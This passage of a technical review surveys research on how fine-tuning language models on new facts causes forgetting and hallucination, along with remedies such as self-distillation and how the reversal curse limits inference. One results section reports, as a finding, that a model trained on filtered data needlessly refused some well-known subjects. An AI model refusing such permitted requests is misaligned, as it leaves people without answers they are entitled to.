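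Results differ on when the damage happens. In the PaLM experiment, Unknown facts did little harm until the model had learned them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models trained on facts about new individuals quickly got worse on the old ones, and learned the new facts more slowly. In the PaLM and Qwen experiments, the first epochs also taught a base model the question format, and the resulting gain in accuracy might have hidden some early damage.

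### Exact scoring and longer answers

Most of these experiments score answers by exact match and treat a drop in accuracy as a rise in hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 of the base model's answers that did not match the reference. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases, and four were more or less specific than the reference. The check covered answers from before fine-tuning, but the training and test questions had the same short format, so differences in wording probably explain little of the later drop in accuracy.

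A mismatch between the answer formats used in fine-tuning and testing can explain most of a decline in accuracy. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions whose answers included an explanation. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the training but not after. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. When the prompt included four demonstrations, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly again. Some answers were really wrong, but counting the whole 21-point drop as forgotten facts would greatly overestimate how much the model forgot.

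This also reveals an ambiguity in the original experiment, which counts every known fact that the fine-tuned model gets wrong as a hallucination, whether the fact is gone from the weights or the model just fails to produce it.

Short questions are also easier to sort than real training data, where one reply may contain twenty claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, adapted the idea to 3,468 conversations used for instruction tuning. They split each reply into claims, asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each claim, and collected two answers to each question. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. Another model then rewrote the replies without the claims that failed, or turned them into refusals if too little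 remained.

The researchers fine-tuned one model on the original replies and another on the rewritten ones, then had both write about 500 people and 500 other subjects. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia or web search results. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Training replies | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
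|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Other subjects | Original | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,460 | 76.6% |
| Other subjects | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,160 | 84.2% |

In the biographies, rewriting removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and 2,500 supported ones. The model refused to write half of the biographies, almost always for people about whom the ordinary model had made false claims. It also unnecessarily refused some well-known subjects outside the biographies.

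The paper's main score for biographies rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but this overstates the improvement because the score counts each refusal as fully supported. Without the 252 refusals, the average is about 52%. The rewritten data had both fewer unknown claims and more refusals, so the totals can't show how much each change contributed.

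## Why learning new facts damages old ones, and how to prevent it

In the smallest model that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new ones. Nothing in the training data contradicted the old facts. The researchers designed experiments to distinguish between three possible explanations.

### Three explanations

The first explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model a habit of answering whether or not its weights support the answer, because every training pair contains an answer. If this habit spreads to all questions, a given number of unknown facts should do the same damage regardless of their subject.

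The second explanation is that a network has a limited number of weights, so new facts may displace old ones when storage runs out. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

The third explanation is interference. If a network represents similar things in similar ways, a change that teaches it about one town will also affect what it outputs about other towns. New facts should then do harm only if their subjects resemble subjects the model already knows. All three explanations could be true at once.

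### A million invented places

To separate them, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented places, each assigned at random to a country. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question was always which country the place is in, and the number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million. The model learned all of them in every run.

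Learning a million new facts about city-like names lowered accuracy on held-out facts about real places by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers instead of names, accuracy fell by 0–4 points, however many identifiers there were. This is strong evidence against the storage explanation, because a million identifiers also have to be stored. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made little difference. At a million facts, accuracy still fell by 38–41 points with city-like names and by 4 with identifiers.

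The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity in the table is the average cosine between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
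|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The results fit interference well, but they rule out only a simple version of the behavioral explanation. A model could learn to guess only on inputs like those it was trained on. Random identifiers look nothing like real cities, so a guessing habit learned from them might not carry over to real cities, while one learned from partly scrambled names would carry over to some extent. That would produce the same order as in the table.

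The model's internal representations also give some evidence of interference. During the first epoch, as the model learned the question format, its representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% with either kind of name. The shift stopped there with identifiers but continued to about 11% with city-like names. These results come from one small model and one type of fact, so it is unclear whether the names of people or companies would behave the same way.

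The experiment also measured only facts that the model had known. Habit seems to matter a great deal for questions the model could never answer. Becker and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen 3 4B on 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in the share of the ordinary replies' factual claims that the base model knew. They then asked each version for 500 biographies.

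| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each version of the training data had the same number of refusals, so the claims in the other replies must have affected how readily the model answered. Going from half known claims to none changed surprisingly little, though the comparison is imperfect because replies in the last version were somewhat shorter.

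### From Bergadena to Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference using an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network could store facts. Each subject has a key k, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and each answer has a direction u. The memory is a single matrix W, which adds up the products of answers and keys for all stored facts:

W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

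To find Milan's country, the network multiplies W by Milan's key and scores each country by comparing the result with that country's direction. It picks the country with the highest score, which is Italy if the network has learned the fact.

Now a developer trains the model on "Bergadena is in Greece". One small training step changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u(Greece) − ū) k(Bergadena)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises Greece's score for Bergadena and lowers the scores of countries the model had thought likely. As the model learns the fact, ū approaches u(Greece) and the steps get smaller.

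But W also holds the fact about Milan. The same step therefore changes Greece's score for Milan:

change = η × [u(Greece) · (u(Greece) − ū)] × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If both keys have length 1, the overlap is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they are opposed.

Suppose Milan has a score of 5.0 for Italy and 4.2 for Greece, and training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.5, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1 to 5.2. If Italy's score stays the same, the model places Milan in Greece. If the training used Loc_fcfb46ee instead of Bergadena, with an overlap of 0.05, Greece's score for Milan would rise only to 4.3, which is still below Italy's.

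In practice a single new fact would rarely have such a large effect. Thousands of facts about different countries push Milan's scores in different directions, and many of these pushes cancel out. According to the theory, what remains grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new places. The chance of forgetting Milan's country increases with

η √(S/d) ÷ m

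where d is the length of the list of numbers in a key and m is the right answer's lead over the next best, 0.8 in the example. Facts with a small lead should be lost more easily. This agrees with the finding that fine-tuning did more damage to facts the model knew only in some prompts than to facts it always recalled.

The theory is greatly simplified. It treats many layers as one matrix and assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, although the experiment showed them moving. The proof also requires the new facts' answers to differ from each other and from the old fact's answer, but the same countries appear repeatedly in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the theory only to predict which kind of name does more damage, not how much.

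Even that prediction fails in one case if we take the similarities in the table as the overlaps. For a million identifiers, S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, S can't exceed 10,000, since no overlap is greater than 1. The identifiers should then have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of about 10. Much of the 0.45 probably comes from a part that all the representations share. Pushes through that part mostly cancel when the new answers are spread evenly over many countries, as they were here.

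### Old facts can be hidden without being erased

If the new answers are not spread evenly, a shared part can do a lot of damage, at least for a while. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two sets of fictitious biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped with only the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed before the network had learned the new facts, partly recovered even though the first set never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. When the new biographies overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

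For example, if all the newly invented towns are in Asia, then early in training, raising the scores of Asian countries for anything that looks like a place name helps with all the new facts at once. Asian countries now score higher than Italy for Milan, though Italy may still score higher than the other European countries. Palit and colleagues found something similar in a very small network. At the lowest point of the collapse, for most old facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers from its own half of the vocabulary.

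The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each of the network's internal representations to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared part reduces the part that distinguishes one town from another. Once the model has learned individual facts about the new towns, the shared part interferes with them, so further training shrinks it and the old answers reappear. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow permanent loss.

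Low accuracy at one point in training therefore doesn't show that the facts are gone. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. Further training alone restored them less reliably, and only when the names of the new subjects gave no clue to the answers.

*How do language models learn facts?*, by Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues (2025), reports a similar early collapse. A small network with 44 million parameters, which had learned the biographies of 64,000 fictitious people, lost old facts within a few hundred training steps. Its attention patterns, which determine how it combines information from different tokens, barely changed. A much simpler network without attention layers behaved similarly. Both results suggest that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and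 store many of the facts.

The same network was overconfident about unknown people even before fine-tuning. If an attribute has 100 equally common values, the best prediction for an unknown person is 1% for each value, which gives a loss of 4.6. The network's loss for unknown people rose above this kind of baseline as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, because it put too much probability on particular wrong values. It was still less confident about unknown people than about those it had learned about, so its confidence remained somewhat informative.

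Dang and colleagues give attention a larger role. In their fine-tuned models, learning about unknown people reduced attention to the person's name in the question, and accuracy fell more when attention fell more. Keeping the output of the attention layers close to its original values prevented much of the damage. But on real-world questions, this constraint improved accuracy even though attention to names fell further, so reduced attention can't be the whole cause.

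### New facts that leak into unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also make a new fact appear where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on strange short texts, one of which associated the color vermilion with joy. Afterwards, a model also used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

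The researchers repeated this with 1,320 texts, each built around one of 12 keywords, and measured how much more probable the keyword became in unrelated sentences on the same theme. They could predict this leakage from the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. Leakage was common when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and rare when it was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to show the pattern. The link between low initial probability and leakage was much weaker when the text was in the prompt and the weights stayed fixed.

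Two changes reduced leakage. Sun and colleagues took the 48 texts that leaked most and added intermediate explanations to make the keyword less surprising. This lowered the median leakage score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models. They also discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes, which lowered the score by 96% in PaLM 2 while the model still learned the text. They could not explain why surprising texts leak more or why this pruning works.

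Similar wording seems to spread errors more than similar meaning does. Dang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning tasks about unknown people and tested it on variants of each task. Performance fell by 25.6% on the original tasks. On variants with similar wording, it fell by 18.8% if the meaning was the same and 16.6% if it was different. With different wording, the drops were 6.7% and 5.9% respectively. This complicates the results for invented places, because Bergadena shares pieces of its spelling with real cities. We can't tell from the experiment whether the damage comes from similar spelling or from the model treating Bergadena as a city.

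### Leaving out new facts or freezing weights

The most direct remedy is to leave facts the model doesn't already know out of the training data, which kept held-out accuracy near 96% in Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model. But developers first have to find out what the model knows, which takes a lot of work for long replies.

Becker and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive method, which removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. In biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 45.1% while their number hardly changed, which implies roughly 2,900 fewer unsupported claims over 500 biographies. Training on the base model's own replies, which can also contain false claims, did not help, and the share of supported claims was 34.0%.

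A developer can also freeze some of the weights. Kaplan and colleagues compared several choices in their main experiment, in which half of the training facts were new:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| One of the three feed-forward matrices ("down") | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| The other two feed-forward matrices | 24.2% | 88.3% |
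| All feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |

The more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost, whichever weights were trained. Training only the attention layers therefore helps mainly by preventing the model from learning new facts. This is useful for a developer who just wants to teach a format, since the model still answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights did not prevent the damage. Preventing it required training only one type of attention matrix.

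### Learning new facts with self-distillation

Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while keeping its output close to that of an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. This copy, the teacher, stayed frozen while they trained the model further on known and new facts. The model in training is called the student. Its loss was

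L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the usual fine-tuning loss on the training answers. L_distill measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's:

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the teacher's probability distribution over possible tokens and p is the student's. The KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p), is zero when the two are identical and large when the student gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher's distribution. Before calculating q and p, the researchers divided the models' scores by a temperature τ of 0.5, which makes likely tokens stand out more. The factor τ² adjusts the size of the loss for this scaling. The weight λ, which they set to 1, determines how much staying close to the teacher matters compared with learning the answer.

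With this loss, the student can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, even when the teacher gives Greece a low probability. Suppose the teacher gives Italy 36%, Spain 30%, Greece 4% and all other countries 30%. If λ and τ are both 1, the total loss for this token is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and 100% for Greece. Greece then gets 52%, Italy 18%, Spain 15% and the others 15%. Greece is now the student's most likely answer, but the other countries keep half the probability the teacher gave them. Standard fine-tuning would keep pushing Greece toward 100%.

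With self-distillation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 93.4% of the new facts and ended at 90.8% on held-out facts, about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under standard fine-tuning. The two larger models kept about 95% of held-out facts, roughly 10 points more than under standard fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much leading models would forget or how much self-distillation would help them.

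The student doesn't have to match the teacher on every token in the vocabulary. In the test with 10,000 city-like names, comparing only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced the loss of old facts from about 10 points to 3. Comparing 76 random tokens did not help. Using a copy saved before any fine-tuning as the teacher slowed the learning of new facts and gave the lowest held-out accuracy of the copies tested, possibly because that copy had not yet learned the question format.

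### Why limits on the weights did less

Other methods limit how much the weights themselves can change. Weight decay pulls all weights toward zero, and a distance penalty pulls them toward an earlier version of the model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is more selective and mainly protects weights that matter for old knowledge. LoRA restricts training to a small correction. The table shows each method at its best setting:

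| Method | Held-out facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The associative-memory theory offers a reason. Learning about Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee can each require an equally large change to W, but only the first risks damaging what the model knows about Milan. A penalty on the size of the change treats both changes the same. Self-distillation instead acts on the scores of the competing answers, where the interference appears.

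Stronger weight penalties protected old facts but reduced how many new facts the model learned. A stricter EWC setting raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, while the share of new facts learned fell to 44.4%. EWC may have been at a disadvantage because it normally uses the old training data to decide which weights to protect. The researchers had no access to the pretraining data and used a sample of known facts instead.

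### Results on other training data

Kaplan and colleagues also tested the two remedies on the Alpaca instructions. Final held-out accuracy was 79.5% after standard fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when they trained only the attention layers. They also used another model to compare the replies with reference answers. It chose the reply over the reference in 38.8% of cases for the base model, 50.5% after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. This comparison used only 200 instructions, so the gap between standard fine-tuning and self-distillation could be chance.

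The same kinds of remedy have protected general abilities less reliably. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares several ways of training instruction-tuned models on new knowledge. Penalizing changes in output prevented losses in mathematics, coding and instruction following for a 3-billion-parameter model on one dataset, but not for three models with 7–8 billion parameters. LoRA reduced one model's drop in instruction following from 14.9 to 4.8 points, but the model learned less, scoring 35.6 on the new material instead of 40.9.

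*MixSD* (2026) describes a different form of self-distillation, which changes the training text. The base model writes a new training answer, with the new fact in its prompt for some tokens and not for others. The answer therefore contains the fact but stays close to what the model would naturally write. Qwen3-8B learned 97% of a set of invented facts when the fact was in the prompt for about half of the tokens. Its average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge was 72.2% before training and 72.4% after, while standard fine-tuning lowered it to 46.1%. The method protected the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, less well. Its score fell from 56.5% to 40.3%, compared with 14.3% after standard fine-tuning.

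### Practising old facts

Developers can also mix old facts into the new training data, which is called replay. When Zucchet and colleagues tried this, it reduced the final loss and helped the network recover old facts, but did not prevent the early collapse. Training on people who appeared rarely in the original data worked much better than training on people who were not in it. Accuracy on the rarely seen people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without a rapid loss of other facts. Using fine-tuning to strengthen weakly learned facts can therefore be much less risky than using it to add new ones.

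The timing of the old facts matters too. Dang and colleagues trained a model on examples about unknown people, then on examples about known people, which made up the final 20% of the training data. Accuracy on held-out people came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Mixing the same examples in random order was less effective, and even a final 5% of known examples clearly beat mixing. Accuracy also recovered for types of fact that the final examples did not cover. Those examples could not have retaught the missing answers, so much of the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

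## The same new facts in the prompt or in the weights

In the experiments with invented places, a model counted as having learned that Bergadena is in Greece if it could answer the question it had trained on. A person who reads that fact can also conclude that Bergadena is in Europe, or mention Bergadena when asked for a Greek town with an odd name. Whether a language model can do this depends heavily on whether the fact is in its prompt or in its weights.

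### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings that all kept the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in new wordings and in both directions. The largest model gave these results:

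| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The model correctly identified Daphne Barrington about half the time, but it never gave her name when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". In models of every size, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. Adding facts about other celebrities in both orders did not help, and neither did using a dataset about ten times as large.

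When the fact was in the prompt, the same models reversed it almost every time. With three demonstrations of the task, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, reversed 97–100% of the statements. So the models could make the inference from a fact in the prompt, but training on the fact did not lead them to make it.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It named their parents correctly 79% of the time. When the researchers asked for the children of the parents it had named, it gave the celebrity's name in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. GPT-4 may have avoided some of these questions because of privacy training, but Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

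Pretraining text usually contains well-known facts in both orders, which is probably why the gap was much smaller in Calderon's study of Wikipedia facts.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so not every swap is a fair test. Milan is in Italy, for example, but "Milan" is only one of thousands of right answers to "Which city is in Italy?" Berglund's descriptions avoid this problem because each was meant to fit a single person.

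### Why training stores one direction

The associative memory from the previous section gives a simple explanation. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington adds this product to the matrix W:

u(A Journey Through Time) k(Daphne Barrington)ᵀ

Her key now retrieves the film. The reverse question multiplies W by the film's key instead, and the new product doesn't map that key to her name. Retrieving her name would require a second product with the roles exchanged, but training doesn't add one because it wouldn't reduce the loss on the original sentence.

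Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives every candidate name the same score when asked a reversed question. They also found that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from near zero to 50%, even though these sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

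A two-by-two matrix shows roughly how this can work. Its columns stand for the person in the question and its rows for the answer, and it leaves out the word for the relation. The forward fact is that Alice's husband is Bob.

```
                 forward fact only      with identity sentences
                 Alice    Bob           Alice    Bob
answer Alice       0       x              1       x
answer Bob         1       0              1       1
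```

The entry x is the reverse fact, which never appears in the training data. Of the matrices that fit the data, training in this simplified setting tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. On the left, the norm is lowest at x = 0. On the right, it is 2.24 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, so the reverse fact gets a positive entry.

Most other remedies make the model predict the name from the description at some point in training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on each text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but the names left intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders makes accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. It attributes the curse to word order rather than to a failure to understand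 inverse relations.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether the curse still affects a more recent model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on reversed questions was near zero. They then preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so that the model sometimes had to fill in the name from the words after it. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on the fictitious celebrities and 16.7% on sentences about nonsense words. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy dropped back to zero.

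Even the successful models seem to store the two directions as separate facts. In the fine-tuned Gemma model, the representation of a reversed fact was far from that of the original. Given the difference between two facts' representations, a simple classifier could not distinguish reversed pairs from unrelated ones. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link might exist.

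### Gemini with the whole dataset in its prompt

Reversal is one kind of inference, and Berglund's comparison of prompting with fine-tuning was a small side experiment. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematically with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of invented facts or put the whole set in the unmodified model's prompt, then asked the same questions. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to several possible completions, without listing the options in the prompt.

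On Berglund's celebrities, Gemini was nearly perfect at reversals when the facts were in the prompt, but scored close to zero when it was fine-tuned on them. Each question had one right name and three wrong ones, so guessing would score about 25%, which is roughly what Gemini scored before fine-tuning. Its score fell because half of the celebrities had appeared in both orders, so during training the model had often produced their names after a description. It then chose those names whatever the question said. Daphne Barrington's name had appeared only at the start of sentences, so the model chose names that had been training targets over hers.

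The near-zero score therefore reflects both a missing link from description to name and a bias toward other names. Berglund's comparison with random names is clearer evidence that the link is missing.

The researchers built three more datasets from nonsense words, so that nothing in them could have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The first had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test was whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The prompted model again did better, but by a smaller margin. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, since the prompted model's accuracy on the celebrity reversals also fell substantially when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense.

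The second dataset consisted of 69 syllogisms. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for example, the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements about troff and yomp. Fine-tuning gave better results than chance, and prompting gave much better ones. Word association could explain the fine-tuned model's correct answers. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" simply because the words are associated. The same association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

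### A connected body of knowledge

The third dataset was closer to what a company might want to teach a model. It described 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on the real world but with nonsense names. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The dataset spread the facts over 2,200 short articles in different styles. Each wrong answer option was true of some other category, so the model could not rule it out by its wording.

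There were four kinds of test:

| Test | Example | Prompt compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A trained fact in new words and the same direction | Somewhat better |
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes, so abmes include gruds | Clearly better |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | Clearly better |
| Held-out category | Training gives only a category's parent, and the model must infer the rest | Hardly better |

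Here fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, unlike in the celebrity experiment. Related facts may have given the model another way to find the answer. If the training text says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can associate eagles with birds in both directions without reversing a sentence. Real documents usually contain many such connections, so a test with isolated facts probably exaggerates how badly fine-tuning will do in practice.

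The held-out categories were hard for both methods. The training text in principle supplied the whole chain of reasoning, but putting that text in the prompt barely helped.

The advantage of prompting also depended on model size. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some of these tests, including syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues tested only two Gemini models, both of which are now old. They also ran a small experiment on a procedure instead of facts, using an invented set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting worked better with few examples, while fine-tuning improved steadily with more examples.

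### Training on conclusions drawn in the prompt

If a model can draw conclusions from facts in its prompt but not from facts in its weights, a developer can prompt it to draw those conclusions and then train on them. Lampinen and colleagues generated this training data in two ways. They gave the model single sentences and asked it to rephrase and reverse them. They also put the full training set in the prompt, picked out one document, and asked the model for everything that followed from that document combined with the others.

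On the celebrity reversals, fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences worked about as well as prompting. It beat prompting in many of the tests on nonsense categories, including some where the questions only rephrased trained facts. It also beat plain fine-tuning in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Splitting documents into single sentences and training on each separately helped. When a document states the same fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the repetition. Without the added inferences, splitting sometimes made results worse.

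This method doesn't improve the model's ability to reverse facts stored in its weights. The model makes the inference while the original fact is in its prompt, and training then stores the conclusion as another fact. That works well when developers can guess what kinds of questions people will ask. The trained model may still miss conclusions that were never written down, and false conclusions go into the training data along with true ones. The method also gives the model more new facts to learn, which could increase the damage to its knowledge of old ones.

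### A fact that answers to only one wording

A fine-tuned model can fail even when the question runs in the same direction as the training sentence. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning facts from learning ways to ask for them. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a small base model, and fictional countries and capitals.

Training had two stages. In the first, one copy of the model saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy saw the same facts in five forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and "Name the capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The researchers then asked for 300 of the new capitals in eight ways:

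| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

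Judging by the first row, both models had learned the new capitals equally well. But in the list form, "- Capital of X:", the model trained only on statements gave none of them, while the other gave 97.7%. The statement-only model still gave none after four times as much training on the new facts.

The list form was new to both models, but it differs only by a hyphen from "Capital of A: B", which one of them had practised in the first stage. Results improved much less for "X's capital is" and "X capital:", the two requests that shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with any practised form. The experiment is good evidence that practice with a form carries over to new facts, but weaker evidence that practice with five forms will cover every other way of asking.

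The first stage helped even when it taught no correct capitals. The model answered 63.9% of the list requests about new facts correctly when the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, and 90.0% when it used currencies instead of capitals. Writing just 5% of the new facts in the five forms during the second stage raised list accuracy on the other new facts from 0% to 38.1%.

The 0% result is partly specific to the small Pythia model. When trained only on statements, a larger Pythia model reached 4.0% accuracy in the list form, Llama-3.2-1B reached 4.8% and Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 60.3%. With five forms in the first stage, all three reached 99.7%. A model already trained on many forms of request, in pretraining or instruction tuning, has less to gain from the added forms.

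### The state just before the answer

Accuracy depended mostly on how the request ended. The model trained on statements failed completely on "- Capital of X:" but got 94.8% right on "- Capital of X is". Putting 30 unrelated tokens in front of a request changed little. These results led Jang and colleagues to look at the last position before the answer.

At each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. It predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state, which Jang's group call the context state. They ran the failing list request and, at an early layer, replaced its context state with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Putting the list form's context state into the statement form cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the hidden state of the country's name had no effect.

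A context state taken from a request about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, and one from a request about a currency reached 94.6%, so the replacement did not work by supplying the answer. The state seems to signal that a stored fact should come next, while the country's name still determines which fact. Much of the signal is a single direction. The researchers computed this direction from neutral prompts by comparing "The value of X is" with "The value of X:", and adding it to the failing list requests raised accuracy to 92.1%.

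The context state also matters during training. In another run, the researchers kept the training sentences the same but shifted the context state toward the states that other request forms produce. They did not shift it at test time. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after random shifts of the same size. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even random shifts helped, raising accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%, while targeted shifts raised it to 99.3%.

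A developer who fine-tunes a model on new facts and tests it in a different format may wrongly conclude that it learned nothing. It is safer to test each fact in both the training wording and several others. If the model succeeds only in the training wording, the fact is in the weights, and more training with other forms may be enough to make it usable, as it was for the small transformer that Vasudeva and colleagues trained. If the model fails even in the training wording, it probably did not learn the fact.

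The opposite mistake is to assume that a score of 99.5% in the training wording means users, who will phrase their questions in their own way, can retrieve the fact. All of Jang's requests go from country to capital, so better request forms would not necessarily fix the reversal curse.

### Fine-tuning against retrieved text

A model often needs more facts than fit in one prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection for passages that resemble the question and puts only those in the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) used 910 multiple-choice questions to compare this method with fine-tuning. The questions were about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They fine-tuned the models through further next-token training on the Wikipedia articles about those events, without question-answer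 pairs.

| Model | Unmodified | Retrieval | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on ten paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
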